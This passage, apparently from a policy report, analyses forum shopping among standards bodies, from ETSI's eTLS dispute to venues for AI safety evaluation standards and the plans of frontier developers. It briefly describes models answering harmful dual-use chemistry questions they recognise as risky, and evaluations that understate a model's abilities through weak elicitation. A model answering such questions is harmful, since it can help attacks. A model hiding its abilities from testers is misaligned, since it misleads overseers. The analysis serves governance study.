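In 2017 Moriarty and Rescorla asked ETSI not to call its monitoring work TLS, a name they said the IETF had used for over twenty years. ETSI answered in *Reply LS to IETF Security area directors on middlebox* (2017) that it did not plan to use the name except to refer to IETF standards. It also disputed the IETF's claim to the name, because the ITU and ISO had approved a "Transport Layer Security Protocol" in the mid-1990s, before the IETF's first version in 1999.

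After "eTLS" appeared the next year, the IETF (2018) sent ETSI a formal complaint on 5 December. Its security directors accepted that an unmodified TLS 1.3 client could connect to an eTLS server, but wrote that the static key broke the assumptions behind TLS 1.3 and made eTLS a "qualitatively different protocol". They asked ETSI to explain by 18 January 2019 how it would keep its promise about the name.

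ETSI (2019) replied on 24 January. By March it had renamed the protocol Enterprise Transport Security, which became the title of the revised *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2019). ETSI kept the static key, and its August 2019 version also kept the option to omit the notice from the certificate when the client's operator had learned about the monitoring in another way.

The IETF's legal position was weaker than the outcome suggests. It said it held copyright in the TLS specifications, but copyright generally protects texts, not short names. ETSI's earlier promise, and the embarrassment of having broken it, may have mattered more. A trademark gives firmer control over a name. The Wi-Fi Alliance, for example, owns several Wi-Fi trademarks and licenses its certification logo only for products that pass its tests.

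A body that controls a standard's name can keep a weaker standard from benefiting from the original's reputation, though it cannot stop another body from publishing one. In Lerner and Tirole's model, users judge a proposal partly by who endorsed it. A buyer who saw "enterprise TLS" could easily have assumed it was a stronger version for businesses, approved by the IETF. W3C never gained this advantage over WHATWG, which kept calling its own text HTML.

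### Reception and adoption

Supporters of eTLS also sought the US government's endorsement. In October 2018 NIST was consulting on McKay and Cooper's *Guidelines for the Selection, Configuration, and Use of Transport Layer Security (TLS)* (2018), a draft that urged federal agencies to support TLS 1.3 by January 2024. EFF reports that the supporters asked NIST to delay the guidelines and recommend eTLS instead. An endorsement would have given the government, a large customer for software makers, a reason to want eTLS. NIST's guidelines still follow the IETF. In 2026 NIST announced that it expected to revise them to match recent IETF drafts on TLS 1.3, and asked whether it should stop recommending that servers support TLS 1.2.

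ETSI's protocol received an entry in the main public catalogue of security vulnerabilities on 26 February 2019. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-9191* (2019) rates its severity at 5.9 out of 10, or medium, because the protocol "does not provide per-session forward secrecy". OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-9191* (2019) lists EFF's article against the protocol as a reference. The catalogue mostly records mistakes in software, but this entry concerns a deliberate feature that ETSI's text had disclosed. The entry reveals no new attack, though it may discourage buyers who check products against the catalogue.

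In *TLS clients should reject static Diffie-Hellman*, Gillmor (2018) proposed that client software refuse to connect to these servers. He warned that a monitoring device with the static key could read a client's traffic, alter messages without detection, and impersonate the client later. Clients would reject any certificate with ETSI's notice and, where possible, remember servers' public numbers and refuse repeated ones. The first check is simple, but it catches only servers that disclose the monitoring, so operators have a reason to omit the notice.

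There are no public figures on how many firms use Enterprise Transport Security. Its low visibility is weak evidence of low use, because the protocol is meant for private networks and works with ordinary clients. A firm needs server software that can keep a static key and monitoring tools that can accept it, so adoption depends on the makers of both. ETSI had not abandoned the work by July 2023, when it asked to register a web address called "enterprise-network-security" (ETSI's *Request for well-known URI*, 2023), apparently to replace one that the IETF had criticised.

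### NIST's guide to monitoring TLS 1.3

The operators found a more useful ally in another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems with private companies. It had presented a project on monitoring TLS 1.3 at the Prague meeting in 2017. NIST published the final guide, *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, in 2025. According to NIST's *Now Available* announcement, the guide shows that firms can get the visibility they need inside their own data centres while using TLS 1.3.

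Several people from the earlier dispute helped with the February 2025 draft (Souppaya, Wells and colleagues, 2025). Russ Housley co-wrote it, and he and his colleagues thanked contributors from JPMorgan Chase and U.S. Bank, including Steven Fenter. The draft's keywords include "break and inspect", which means decrypting traffic at a device in its path, and "bounded lifetime", which refers to keys that a server reuses for a limited period. This kind of key reuse is close to ETSI's design, although NIST describes its example systems as compliant with the standards.

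The guide supports both sides of the original argument. NIST accepted that many firms need to decrypt their own traffic to meet security and regulatory requirements, so the operators' problem was real. It also demonstrated several ways to do this, which supports critics who said that the IETF did not need to change TLS. But the work took years and relied on specialised products from several companies, much as the operators had predicted. Some engineers still objected to the approach. John Preuß Mattsson (2024) of Ericsson argued that any monitoring should happen on the computers at either end of the connection and expose as little data as possible.

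NIST's draft is also indirect evidence that ETSI's protocol had not become the usual solution by 2025. The draft still described firms as having to choose between TLS 1.2 and some other method of monitoring TLS 1.3. NIST's project would have had little purpose if most firms were already using ETSI's protocol.

### Wiretapping standards

The IETF had refused a related feature in 2000. Telephone companies in many countries must be able to tap a customer's line when a court or other authority orders it. As calls began to move to the internet, engineers asked whether the IETF should build interception into its protocols. In *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (RFC 2804), its leadership said the IETF would not consider such requirements when writing standards. They argued that laws differed too much between countries and that the extra features would make protocols more complex and less secure.

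The policy took no position on whether wiretapping was right. It encouraged designers of interception methods to publish them so that others could look for flaws. In 2004, Cisco engineers described their company's method in an IETF document that was not a standard. Moriarty and Rescorla cited the policy in their 2017 complaint to ETSI.

Telecom bodies were already writing interception standards when the IETF refused to. The US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires carriers to make interception possible. A carrier counts as compliant if it follows a published standard from an industry association or standards body. The Telecommunications Industry Association and a committee of ATIS, another industry group, published such a standard in 1997. EU governments agreed on common interception requirements in 1995, and in 1999 ETSI published a standard for delivering intercepted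 calls to the authorities. Since this work began before the IETF's decision, it was not forum shopping under the four conditions.

In both cases another body published a feature that the IETF had refused, but the reasons to adopt it were very different. Carriers were legally required to make interception possible, so they had to buy equipment that supported it, which guaranteed manufacturers a market. Banks had to keep readable records, but no law required them to use static keys. They could stay with TLS 1.2 or monitor traffic another way, and software makers could ignore ETSI's protocol without breaking any rule.

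The IETF's refusal still limited what interception could achieve. Its protocols gave the authorities no built-in access, and the US law did not require carriers to decrypt messages they had no key for. The security risk was also real, as intruders showed in 2004 and 2005 when they misused interception software in Vodafone Greece's network to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. The widespread adoption of the telecom standards is therefore not evidence that the IETF was wrong to refuse.

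The section of the US law that let carriers rely on industry standards also let the FCC order additions if a standard required too little. The FBI complained that the 1997 standard left out capabilities it needed, and in 1999 the FCC ordered the industry to add several of them.

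## Where AI safety and evaluation standards are written

At the end of 2026, an AI developer can take work on safety and testing to at least nine venues. Four are established standards bodies or their committees, two belong to governments, and three are consortia. Their subjects range from vocabulary to cybersecurity, but the most important documents for AI safety are evaluation standards, which specify how to test an AI system for dangerous abilities or behaviour and how to report the results. Few of these exist so far. No venue yet has both a detailed method for testing the most advanced (frontier) models and a law that relies on it.

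| Venue | Who may join | Who decides | Are drafts public? | Output on evaluating advanced models | Legal role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies; companies take part through them | National bodies, one vote each | Working documents need a login; some national bodies show late drafts | General overview of AI testing; unfinished parts on red teaming and generative AI | Voluntary, but European bodies can adopt its texts |
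| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national bodies; companies take part through them | National bodies | Only from the public enquiry onwards | Little specific to frontier models | Supports the EU AI Act |
| ETSI's committee on securing AI | Companies and other organisations, directly | Members; national bodies vote on full European standards | Full European standards, at public enquiry | Security testing before release | Voluntary |
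| IEEE | Individuals or companies, depending on the project | Working group, then a wider ballot | Mainly participants | Standard on bias; project on criteria for language models | Voluntary |
| NIST and its AI centre | Anyone may comment; firms may sign research agreements | NIST officials | Yes | Drafts on benchmarks and uplift studies; assessments of particular models | Voluntary |
| Network of government AI institutes | Governments | Member institutes | Mainly finished documents | First guide to good practice, July 2026 | Voluntary |
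| Frontier Model Forum | Developers of frontier models | Member companies | Mainly finished reports | Technical reports on testing | Voluntary |
| MLCommons | Companies, universities and individuals | Members | Partly; some test questions stay secret | Safety benchmarks | Voluntary |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Companies that pay dues; outsiders may contribute | Board for money, maintainers for each protocol | Yes | None; it maintains protocols | Voluntary |

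### The established bodies

ISO and the IEC set up a joint AI committee, SC 42, in 2017. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, count 45 participating countries and 25 observers. By July 2026 the committee had published 44 standards and had 48 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. Many cover terminology, data quality and management. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and Anthropic is among the companies that use it.

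SC 42 is also writing a series on testing, ISO/IEC 42119. The overview, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), applies older software-testing standards to AI. In April 2025, ISO registered a part on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Singapore proposed another part, on benchmarks and red teaming for generative AI, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. A working group has drafted that part, but ISO still lists it at an early stage. These two unfinished parts come closest to an evaluation standard for frontier models.

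The European committee, JTC 21, writes standards that the European Commission requested in May 2023 to support the EU AI Act. Slides from the Council of the EU show that the deadline slipped from April 2025 to August 2026. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work, including a small drafting group for six delayed texts. With a smaller group, fewer people see the text while it is still easy to change. JTC 21 drafts are confidential until the public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

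JTC 21's quality management standard, EN 18286, took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the parts of the law it covers, so JTC 21's texts have more legal weight than those of any other venue in the table. But the standards requested from JTC 21 concern high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and education. For general-purpose models, including frontier models, the Act relies on a separate code of practice.

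ETSI, which published the TLS variant for banks, has a committee on securing AI. Its standard EN 304 223 requires security tests before an AI system's release and encourages developers to use independent testers, according to *Europe's New AI Security Standard* by HackerOne, which sells such tests. These tests check whether an attacker could misuse or manipulate a system or extract secrets from it, which is only part of finding out whether a model is dangerous.

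The Commission left ETSI out of its request for AI Act standards. According to *Bias baked in*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, this was reportedly because US and Chinese companies had become dominant in ETSI. If so, the Commission itself chose between standards bodies based on who their members were. The choice did not keep those companies out, since a multinational can join CEN and CENELEC's work through the national body of any country where it has an office.

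The IEEE has so far concentrated its AI work on ethics. It published a standard on bias in 2024, and its project P3419 will set criteria for evaluating large language models. No AI law gives an IEEE standard the status that a harmonised standard has in Europe.

### Government institutes

NIST's AI centre has had three names in under three years: the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (from 2025), and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change followed the US government's wider switch from the term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call,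 *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) signs voluntary testing agreements with developers, leads evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and helps industry develop voluntary standards. Its tasks also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and working for US dominance of international standards. A developer that dislikes a European requirement may therefore have an ally in the office that tests its models.

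NIST has published more detail on evaluation than the formal bodies have. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on a draft guide to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a second draft for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. In a typical uplift study, two groups do the same task, only one group uses the model, and researchers compare the results.

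The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Developers cannot join, though companies attend some of its meetings.

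The network completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute. The voluntary guide builds on NIST's draft on benchmarks. It advises outside evaluators on choosing a test that suits the question, keeping results comparable, finding out the most a model can do, and deciding what records to keep.

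### Consortia

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only companies that build frontier models can become members. The Forum publishes technical reports on how these companies test their models and manage the risks, so its members write advice that they themselves would have to follow.

MLCommons has a wider membership of companies and universities, and became known for its tests of computing speed. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a benchmark that scores a model's answers to prompts in twelve categories of hazard, from violent crime to weapons. MLCommons keeps some prompts secret so that developers cannot train a model to pass. AILuminate mainly measures whether a model responds safely to an ordinary user, and is less informative about what the model could do for a skilled attacker who had removed its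 safeguards.

The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 for software that lets AI agents use tools and work with other programs. Anthropic contributed its Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect a model to outside data and tools, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among the first members. These are compatibility standards, which rivals have good reason to share, and the Agentic AI Foundation does not write safety tests.

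### Where the leading developers take part

Large technology companies take part in formal standards work much more than younger AI companies do. An investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory identified current employees of Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google and Huawei on JTC 21. Meta and most of these companies sit on the AI committee of Britain's BSI, which still takes part in European standards work. The investigation did not name OpenAI or Anthropic among the companies it found.

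Experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said OpenAI was largely absent from formal standards work. They said companies like it have no tradition of taking part and little reason to spend time learning the procedures, because a model works without any international standard. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

OpenAI and Anthropic are more active at the newer venues. Besides their roles in the two consortia, both have had agreements with NIST's centre since August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed later, and the centre renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*). The agreements give developers regular contact with the officials who write NIST's guides, but no vote on the text.

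OpenAI's absence from formal standards bodies may reflect a preference for friendlier venues, but it does not meet all four conditions for forum shopping, because OpenAI was not reacting to stricter standards.

### Why evaluation is hard to standardise

Testing methods change faster than formal procedures can follow. Frontier developers release several new models in the 18 to 36 months it takes to write an ISO standard. The ISO part that Singapore proposed covers systems that take text prompts and return text. Many current models also act as agents, which run programs, use websites and work through long tasks, so the standard may fit only some of the systems developers sell by the time ISO publishes it. The government network plans to give agents particular attention in its next guides.

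A benchmark also loses value once developers can see it, because a model may have learned the answers in training. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), CAISSI and Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, withheld the data for DualChem from developers. DualChem is their benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or harmful purposes. Canada's AI institute likewise recommends that evaluators disclose their methods but withhold sensitive data on weapons and cyberattacks. A formal standard, which anyone can buy, can therefore describe how to build and run such a test but cannot include the questions, so whoever holds them still decides how hard the test is.

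Results also depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's full ability. A model may fail a task with one attempt and no tools but pass with fifty attempts and a search engine. A developer that wants to report little danger could fully comply with a loosely worded standard while putting little effort into elicitation. A standard can prevent this by specifying the number of attempts and the tools, but those details go out of date fastest.

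Scores are also difficult to interpret. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They generally answered half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway, and they rated the seriousness of questions very differently from the experts. These results indicate how much chemistry a model knows and how cautious it is, but not what level is acceptable. That depends on how a society weighs useful research against the chance of an attack, and chemists have no special authority on that question.

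Few people can test AI models for safety. Testers need access to the model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off, and specialists in fields such as biological weapons. Developers control the access, and most of the specialists work for them, for government institutes or for a small number of testing firms. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests that companies produce themselves or buy from testers they have chosen. "Entirely" is too strong, because government institutes also test models under agreements with developers, but those agreements are voluntary too. A standards committee would lack much of the knowledge it needs if it excluded developers, even though they have a stake in what it decides.

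### The Oxford proposal

Huw Roberts of the Oxford Internet Institute and Marta Ziosi of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards. They concluded that ISO and similar bodies should not try to standardise the newest methods. In their 2025 paper, they propose that formal bodies write general standards on well-understood matters, such as how a company should organise its risk management. Newer institutions, including MLCommons and the government institutes, would write the detailed specifications and revise them often. For instance, a formal standard might require a developer to test a model for a certain hazard, and an MLCommons benchmark could supply the test.

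They considered letting consortia replace the formal bodies, as the IETF did for internet standards, but rejected this because companies have less reason to agree on strict safety standards than on compatibility standards, unless someone outside presses them. They also considered having the formal bodies use their fast-track procedures more, but those procedures are still slow compared with AI development and give companies a better chance of getting a text through without close scrutiny.

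Formal bodies, consortia and institutes now publish overlapping documents, and a developer can follow whichever suits it. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees felt overwhelmed by the number of options and named the overlap as one reason few companies adopt the formal standards. Roberts and Ziosi expect their division to reduce forum shopping. Each institution would keep to its own layer and the layers would refer to one another, so a developer would have fewer substitutes.

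The proposal would work only if the general standard named a particular specification or set a minimum that every specification had to meet. If it required only "a recognised benchmark", developers could choose among benchmarks instead of among standards bodies, and might still pick the most lenient. The newer institutions also work most closely with developers. Roberts and Ziosi see this as a source of expertise, but it also gives developers more influence over the details that determine how demanding a test is.

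The partnerships are incomplete. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many company members, have formal links with SC 42 that let them see its documents. ISO lists about thirty organisations with such links, including the European Commission, the OECD and the European trade unions. The list does not include the Frontier Model Forum or the network of government institutes. Roberts and Ziosi also found that the institutes had weak ties with formal standards bodies.

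Their main case was fairness in language models, which differs from the testing of dangerous abilities because fairness law varies between countries. One interviewee said that it would be illegal in Britain to use a standard based on the US four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's is a possible sign of discrimination. Governments disagree less about whether a model should help someone make a nerve agent, so a detailed international standard for testing dangerous abilities may be easier to reach, though the problem of speed applies to both kinds of standard.

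### Company influence in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of JTC 21's participants, and their code of conduct forbids meeting attendees from revealing who else was there. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who said they took part, or whom colleagues described as taking part. It found 143, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society.

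The count is incomplete, since the Commission puts the number of experts at more than 200. It is also less one-sided than the 55% suggests. That figure includes consultants, whose clients nobody has to disclose, and companies alone make up 38%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. Fewer than a quarter, about 13 people, worked for US firms. They made up roughly a tenth of everyone identified, about as many as came from civil society.

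The stronger evidence concerns how companies use their seats. A firm with offices in several countries can join several national bodies, which cast the votes. One expert described people from seven countries who raised their hands to make very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, though a delegation's leader must present the position its national body has agreed. An official on one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work there and at most five write the text. With so few people active, a company that can pay someone to attend full time has influence beyond its share of the membership. Most of these accounts come from anonymous sources, and Corporate Europe Observatory started with a view on the matter. But the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed that large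 companies have an advantage in resources.

Trade unions and groups representing consumers, the environment and small firms have a guaranteed place but no vote. They may join any working group as experts, sit in the main committee as observers and comment on drafts, according to CEN and CENELEC (2026).

The Commission acknowledged that industry supplies most of the participants. It called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, which need industry's knowledge, and said that civil society clearly had more experts in AI standards work than in work on other safety laws. A committee does need people who build the systems to write a workable test. But that need justifies their presence in the working groups better than their weight in national votes or the secrecy about who pays the consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who found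 that the Commission's reply of February 2026 had clarified several points but that important issues remained.

### Capture and movement

Forum shopping differs from capture in that it moves the work to another venue. A company that can shape the text in JTC 21 has little reason to take the work elsewhere, so strong company influence there is not evidence of forum shopping. Such influence may even explain why a venue loses no projects.

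The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 involved both committees. According to an expert who sat on both, US technology companies pressed JTC 21 to use this SC 42 standard for the quality management rules in the AI Act. A Microsoft employee who had edited the ISO text also edited the corresponding project at JTC 21. The ISO standard covers an organisation's processes, while the Act regulates products. The Act also defines risk as risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the standard defines it as risk to the organisation, which would have let a firm weigh harm to people's rights against its own profits.

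If JTC 21 had accepted the ISO text, the companies would have kept their seats in Europe while SC 42 in effect made the decision. They would have faced less demanding requirements, but the move would not have met the first of the four conditions, because ISO published 42001 in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act. JTC 21 instead reviewed the ISO text line by line, kept what fitted and wrote its own standard, EN 18286. The argument delayed the start of that work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay, but nobody has produced direct evidence.

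Capture and movement also need different remedies. Funding civil society, giving votes to groups that now only observe, and requiring consultants to name their clients would all make capture harder. But companies that lost influence might then take their work to another venue, unless the law requires the original venue's standard. Membership counts can hide such a move. If the eight current Microsoft and IBM employees whom Corporate Europe Observatory identified left JTC 21, companies' share of its members, not counting consultants, would fall from 38% to 34%. The committee would look more balanced even if Microsoft and IBM had taken their projects to a venue with weaker rules.

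## What AI developers have done when a venue asked for more

In 2025 and 2026, AI developers refused some commitments, asked one government to accept another's rules in place of its own, and began to plan their own standards body. None of these cases meets all four conditions for forum shopping. The closest is a September 2026 White House accord, which Meta's chief executive reportedly drafted after opposing a government-backed standards body.

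### The EU's code of practice

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means the models are capable enough to cause very large-scale harm. A code of practice describes one way to meet these duties. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter, and they finished in July 2025 after nine months, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The code also has chapters on transparency and copyright.

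Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a company with such a model takes on these main tasks:

1. It writes a framework that explains how it will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept.
2. It considers at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people.
3. It tests the model throughout the model's life, with methods at least as good as the state of the art. It may use a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk.
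4. It goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and it reports its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office.

Because the code refers to the state of the art, its requirements rise as testing improves, without amendments. It is less strict about results, since each company sets its own limit for acceptable risk. Two signatories could run equally good tests, get the same scores and reach opposite decisions about release.

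The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. An earlier version of the list had 28. Eight of those, none of them leading developers, are no longer listed, and one new name has been added.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). He also argued that it could slow AI development in Europe and affect European companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. OpenAI, by contrast, described the code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in the region.

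A company may sign a code without liking the rules. Mistral and several other European companies had asked the EU to delay the whole Act by two years. When the Commission declined, Mistral signed the code anyway, so in Hirschman's terms it used voice but did not exit.

Meta refused to sign the code but did not move to a rival one, because none appeared elsewhere. Unlike a patent owner that sent the IEEE a negative letter, Meta kept its legal duties and gave up only the ready-made way of meeting them. A company that does not sign must still show that it complies with the Act in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and it may face closer scrutiny, as ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* reported.

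Either Kaplan's legal objection or a wish to do less testing could explain Meta's refusal. The evidence of compliance that Meta gives the AI Office could help show which explanation is better. If it covers the same four dangers with tests of similar quality, Meta probably objected to the wording and the legal risk. If Meta tests less, or only after release, a wish to avoid testing becomes the better explanation. The Commission's powers to demand information and access to models began only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Much of what the Commission receives will be commercially sensitive, so outsiders may have to rely on what the AI Office chooses to publish.

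xAI signed the safety chapter alone and has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. It therefore accepted the part of the code that deals with testing. Critics who count xAI as a company that partly avoided the code are right, but its refusal is not evidence that xAI was avoiding safety evaluation.

### OpenAI's letter to California

In the summer of 2025, California's legislature was considering SB 53, a bill on transparency and safety at companies that build frontier models. On 11 August, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. Lehane proposed that if a company had signed the EU code, California should presume it complied with the state's rules, PYMNTS reported. In the same letter, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to build agreements with NIST's AI centre into "any compliance pathway".

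OpenAI gave duplication as its reason for the request. When it published the letter, it warned that some of the 1,000 AI bills before state legislatures could become a "patchwork of state rules" that slowed innovation without improving safety. The newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called the request "regulatory arbitrage" presented as harmonisation. Regulatory arbitrage means using differences between sets of rules to escape the stricter ones.

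Both descriptions have some basis, because the two substitutes OpenAI offered are very different. Lehane wrote that the EU code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. If so, a company that followed the code would do most of what the state wanted, and a second set of paperwork would add little. But Californian officials could not enforce the code, under which companies report to an office in Brussels.

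The federal agreements are a much weaker substitute because they are voluntary, they do not replace a public safety plan, and NIST's centre has already renegotiated two of them. A state that accepted one as compliance would be relying on terms that others wrote and could change.

OpenAI was asking for equivalence, since no work changed venue. The evidence of its motive is unusually good because OpenAI wrote that it wanted to avoid separate state requirements. It is still unclear which requirements it most wanted to avoid, and an internal comparison of SB 53 with the code and the federal agreements would help answer that. A comparison that listed repeated forms and conflicting definitions would support OpenAI's account, while one that listed duties found only in California would support its critics.

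California enacted SB 53 that September. Less than a year later, after cybersecurity incidents of its own, OpenAI was asking the state for more regulation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). That change of position suggests that OpenAI doesn't always look for the lightest rules. But a large company can gain from stricter rules that its smaller rivals find harder to meet.

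### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of leading AI developers, issued its first advice on safety evaluations in 2024. ISO registered its red-teaming project only in April 2025, so the Forum cannot have taken that project from ISO. No formal standards body had tightened a rule on frontier testing that the Forum's founders needed to avoid.

It is harder to tell whether the Forum's advice influenced ISO's later work. The Forum has no formal link to SC 42, but members such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon also have staff who work on formal standards and could bring the Forum's methods to a national committee. Submission records that name the source of each passage in an ISO draft would show whether this happened.

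The Forum may still have displaced formal work by drawing away testing specialists, who are scarce. OpenAI helped found the Forum while staying largely out of the formal bodies. If its specialists would otherwise have gone to ISO, the formal standards are worse as a result, even though no project moved. But those specialists might not have gone to ISO even without the Forum.

### The Model Context Protocol

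In December 2025, Anthropic gave up control of its Model Context Protocol by transferring it to a consortium, the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. No standards body had hosted the protocol before, so none had tightened its rules, although the transfer looks more like a move between venues because an existing standard changed hands.

Ordinary commercial motives are enough to explain why Anthropic gave up sole ownership, because rivals have reason to be wary of a protocol that a competitor could change alone. In Lerner and Tirole's model, this would be a concession to users. But Anthropic chose a venue where each protocol's own maintainers decide what goes into it, much as BPEL's sponsors kept control of their text at OASIS.

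### A standards authority without the government

The most ambitious new venue is still a plan. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. He modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA writes rules and punishes members who break them, but a federal agency supervises it.

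The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by early 2027. The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

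The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. It would also turn developers' voluntary promises into specific practices. The planners had not decided whether it should test models itself, as NIST's AI centre does now. Some of them doubted that the centre had the resources for increasingly complicated tests, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an account of The Information's report. No one had explained what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

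This case fails the first condition for forum shopping because the government had declined to act and had not tightened anything, though the work did shift from a plan with public oversight to one without it. The companies had wanted federal oversight, which suggests that they were not trying to avoid it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays the report that the federal version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had opposed the order, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves before the government got involved.

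A body run by three leading developers could also write rules that suit them and burden others. Some people in the industry fear that it would become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, which anyone can download. Meta and many of those developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Another sceptic, who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, observed that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution.

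The three companies could have asked the Forum to take on this work, but Meta is also a member. A new organisation would let the three proceed without a company that objected. That may be part of its appeal, though nobody involved has said so.

The authority's first standards will be better evidence of forum shopping, or its absence, than the authority's origins. If the standards are less strict than the EU code, and members ask regulators in Brussels or California to accept the authority's approval in place of the regulators' own requirements, the case will come much closer to forum shopping. The founding rules will also matter, especially those on who votes on a standard and whether a company under assessment can choose or dismiss its auditor.

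### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after the report of the planned authority, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Some of the companies already did some of this or had promised to.

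The accord has no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism to enforce it. The text leaves room for a later law.

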